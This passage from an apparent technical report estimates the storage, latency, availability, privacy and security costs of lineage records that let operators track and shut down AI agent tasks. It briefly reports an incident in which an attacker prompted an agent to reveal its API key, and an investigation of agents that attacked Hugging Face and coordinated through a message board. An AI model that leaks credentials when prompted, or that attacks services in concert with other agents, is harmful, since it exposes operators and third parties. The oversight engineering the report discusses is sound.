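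| Screenshots | 500 MB | $48,000 | $400,000 | $4.8 million |

The bottom two rows depend heavily on the assumed sizes, but the top and bottom rows are so far apart that better estimates would not change the ranking. Extending retention from 30 days to a year multiplies every row by about twelve. Keeping lineage events for the extra eleven months costs less than $150 a month even at a million runs a day, so storage cost is no reason to delete them after 30 days.

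At this rate, Meta's 30 days of sampled traces would cost about $350,000 a month, while its 22-month record of services would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

Careless recording can make the text much larger than the transcript. An agent normally sends the whole conversation so far to the model at every call. If each call adds k tokens and each span stores its full prompt, then n calls store:

k × n × (n + 1) ÷ 2 tokens

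With 100 calls of 2,000 new tokens each, the spans hold 10.1 million tokens, about 50 times the 200,000 tokens of new text. Shah and Kathrotia avoid this duplication by keeping the text in a separate store and putting only a pointer and a hash in each record.

Commercial tracing services typically charge for incoming data, in addition to any charge for storing it. At a million runs a day, every 10 cents per gigabyte charged for incoming data would add about $600 a year for the starts and ends of tasks, $84,000 for spans without text and $730,000 for full text. A shorter retention window doesn't reduce this charge. Meyer and Cai, writing for Datadog, warn that sending every span also slows queries and can shorten the retention window. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues found that some vendors limited the volume by switching to head-based sampling or dropping spans above thresholds as low as 34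 spans per second per host.

### The load of capturing everything

Recording everything also uses processor time and network capacity that sampling was originally meant to save. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that exports every trace needs 100 times the collector capacity of one with 1% head-based sampling, even if collectors scale perfectly.

They measured the effect on the application with two services that did no work except pass requests along:

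| Tracing method | Peak requests per second | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71,000 | – |
| Head-based sampling at 1% | 70,200 | 1.1% |
| Hindsight, which writes everything to local memory | 70,400 | 0.9% |
| Export of every span, for tail-based sampling | 41,400 | 41.7% |

Exporting every span used 4.5 processor cores, and the collector still dropped 94% of the trace data. Hindsight used 0.3 cores. Writing trace data therefore takes little processor time, and most of the overhead comes from sending it elsewhere.

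This test exaggerates the loss for real applications, because the services did no other work. In the larger test with 93 services, the loss was 14%. Agent tasks spend most of their time waiting for models and tools, so their relative loss should be even smaller.

Lineage events produce far less traffic than either test. A million families a day, each with sixteen tasks, produce about 370 events per second on average, while the smallest load in Meyer and Cai's sizing guide for collectors is 1,000 spans per second. An operator could therefore record every lineage event and still apply head-based sampling to full spans, avoiding most of the load of complete tracing.

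### Waiting for the write

The launcher must wait for the store to confirm a lineage event before starting the child. Published measurements cover only part of that delay. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder added a median of 48 microseconds per action. Every hundredth action closed a batch, so the 99th percentile was about 4 milliseconds, or 30 milliseconds when the recorder also signed a transaction for a public blockchain. Shah and Kathrotia measured a median of 15 microseconds for a delegation entry.

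Both are prototypes, and Bindschaedler and colleagues ran theirs on a single machine. The figures exclude sending the event to another machine and waiting for it to be safely stored there, which usually takes milliseconds. A reasonable planning figure is 10 milliseconds.

If the store numbers children one at a time, the delays under a single parent add up. The last of the sixteen tasks, C4, waits for one root write, three subagent writes and four writes for C's jobs. At 10 milliseconds each, these writes delay C4's start by 80 milliseconds. That is hardly noticeable next to a single model call, which can easily take a second.

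The delay grows with the number of children. An agent that starts 1,000 jobs one by one would spend ten seconds waiting. The store can avoid this by saving 1,000 events and raising the counter by 1,000 in one transaction, so the whole group waits for one write. Services that handle ordinary web requests have a harder problem, because adding a 10-millisecond write before a five-millisecond call would triple the time it takes.

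### Keeping the store available

Tasks can't start while the store is down, so the operator has to pay for a store that rarely fails. The usual method is to keep copies on several machines. Suppose the store has three copies, needs two of them to accept a write, and each is down a share p of the time, independently of the others. The store is then unavailable for:

3p² − 2p³

If each copy is down 1% of the time, the store is down about 0.03% of the time, or 13 minutes in a 30-day month. A single copy would be down for more than seven hours. Copies often fail together, for instance after a faulty software update, so actual downtime will be longer.

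The harm from an outage depends on how much work it delays. At a million runs a day, a 13-minute outage delays about 9,000 runs, most of which can start again afterwards. It could be much more serious during an incident, when the operator also needs the store to list the tasks. A separate read-only copy would help, but the operator would have to check whether it includes the latest events.

Bindschaedler and colleagues make the opposite choice for anchoring, in which the recorder periodically publishes a 32-byte fingerprint of its entries on a public blockchain so that nobody can later rewrite them unnoticed. If the blockchain is unavailable, agents keep working and the recorder publishes later. This is sensible, since a late fingerprint leaves a period in which tampering could go unnoticed but doesn't hide a running task.

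The cost of anchoring depends on the number of fingerprints, not the number of events. From measured use and assumed fees, Bindschaedler and colleagues project that one fingerprint per 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network and $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. At that rate, an operator with a billion events a day would pay about $8.4 million a year even on the low-cost network, far more than for storage. One fingerprint a minute would cost about $1,200 a year on the low-cost network and $3.6 million on the main one.

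Most operators don't need anchoring for a shutdown. It helps mainly when two organizations disagree and neither trusts the other's records. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider hash chains with write-once storage sufficient for internal audits.

### Personal data

A rule that keeps records until a year after a family of tasks ends can conflict with privacy law, especially if the records include prompts and outputs. Shah and Kathrotia list user data in audit records as an open problem that needs explicit rules on retention and access.

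The operator can reduce the conflict by storing text separately from links. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the content of each action and store it outside the hash chain, which holds only hashes and basic metadata. The operator can then delete the content without breaking the chain, whereas deleting an entry from the chain itself would look like tampering.

Destroying an encryption key has the same effect as deleting the content it encrypts, but the recorder derives each event's key from a key for the whole batch, so anyone who still has the batch key can recreate the event's key. To erase one event, the operator has to replace or destroy the batch key and preserve access to the other events some other way. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that this satisfies the GDPR. In their view, that depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining metadata can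 still be linked to a person.

The last condition applies to lineage events too. A label such as "root/C/4" reveals little, but "claims-review-for-J-Smith" identifies someone. Even a random label may count as personal data if another table links it to a customer. Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing fixed identifiers as keyed hashes, which only someone with the key can match to the originals.

An operator can shut down a family of tasks without knowing the customer's name. It could give each family a random label, keep the table that links families to customers separately, and delete a customer's row when the law requires it. The family would remain on record, and an operator who knew any task in it could still stop the rest. But the operator could no longer stop everything that customer had started, so it would be better to end the customer's tasks before deleting the row.

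A hash can't replace a screenshot, because an auditor needs the image itself. Shah and Kathrotia suggest cropping screenshots or blacking out personal details before archiving them, which also reduces storage.

### A list of every running agent

An attacker who can read a lineage store can see which agents are running, on which machines, and which agents started them. One who can write to it can do more damage, because closing a family stops its work and deleting an entry may hide a task.

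An incident at METR (2026) shows how such a system can become exposed. A METR app, written largely by AI, had a flaw that silently switched off authentication, and it was open to the public internet for several days. An attacker, who probably found the app by searching newly registered websites, prompted an agent to reveal its key for a model provider. The attacker also installed a key for lasting access and used about $600,000 worth of model credits over three weeks, which the provider had given METR for free.

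The loss from the METR app attack would have paid for about ten years of storage in the 187 TB illustration. However, the app was not a lineage store, and a store without prompts or model keys would have been less valuable to this attacker.

If the authentication service breaks, the store should reject all requests instead of accepting them all. It should hold labels but no credentials, so that nobody can use a stolen copy to act as an agent. Launchers need permission to add entries but not to delete them, and only a few operators should be able to close families. These measures require engineering time and regular review, whether the operator runs ten agents a day or a million.

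### Reading the records

In the Hugging Face investigation, analysis cost far more than storage. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 in free API credits from OpenAI over six days. That is about $300 for each of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, although some of the credits went to analyzing the message board. If the transcripts averaged 20 MB, storing all of them would cost about $8 a year.

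The money was spent on AI agents that read the transcripts and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators judged that a similar study in the same time would have been "completely infeasible" without the agents.

The cost of reviewing a transcript depends on how closely someone needs to read it. At $300 each, Anthropic's review of 9.2 million flagged transcripts would have cost about $2.8 billion, so it was presumably much shallower than a $300 review, and its transcripts may have been much shorter.

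A lineage record would have saved only part of the expense in the Hugging Face case. It could have listed the tasks each launcher started within seconds of a query, without a model reading anything. It could not have shown why the agents attacked Hugging Face, or which of them had coordinated through the message board. Organizations that keep full transcripts to answer such questions should also budget for reading them, since transcripts are of limited use in an investigation if nobody can afford to search them.

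### Costs at different scales

For an operator with 1,000 agent families a day, a year's lineage events come to 6 GB and cost about 16 cents a month to store. The main expense is building and securing the launcher and the store. This cost is mostly fixed, so it burdens small operators most. They can reduce it by using a database they already run and accepting occasional delays when that database is down.

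At a million families a day, storing the events still costs very little. The operator needs several copies of the store and staff who can repair it at any hour, but could spread that cost over many more tasks. Full text is the bigger concern at this scale. With one-year retention, storing it costs more than $10,000 a month above around 50,000 runs a day, and screenshots reach that cost at around 2,000 runs a day.

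Meyer and Cai write that large clusters generate more than 10 billion spans a day. If a company treated every internal request as a task and recorded a 512-byte event for each span, storing a year's records would cost about $50,000 a month. The store would also have to confirm about 116,000 events per second, and each confirmation would delay a call that may last only a few milliseconds. If one request in 1,000 starts an agent or a job that can outlive it, recording only those requests would reduce the storage bill to about $50 a month and the load to about 116 events per second.
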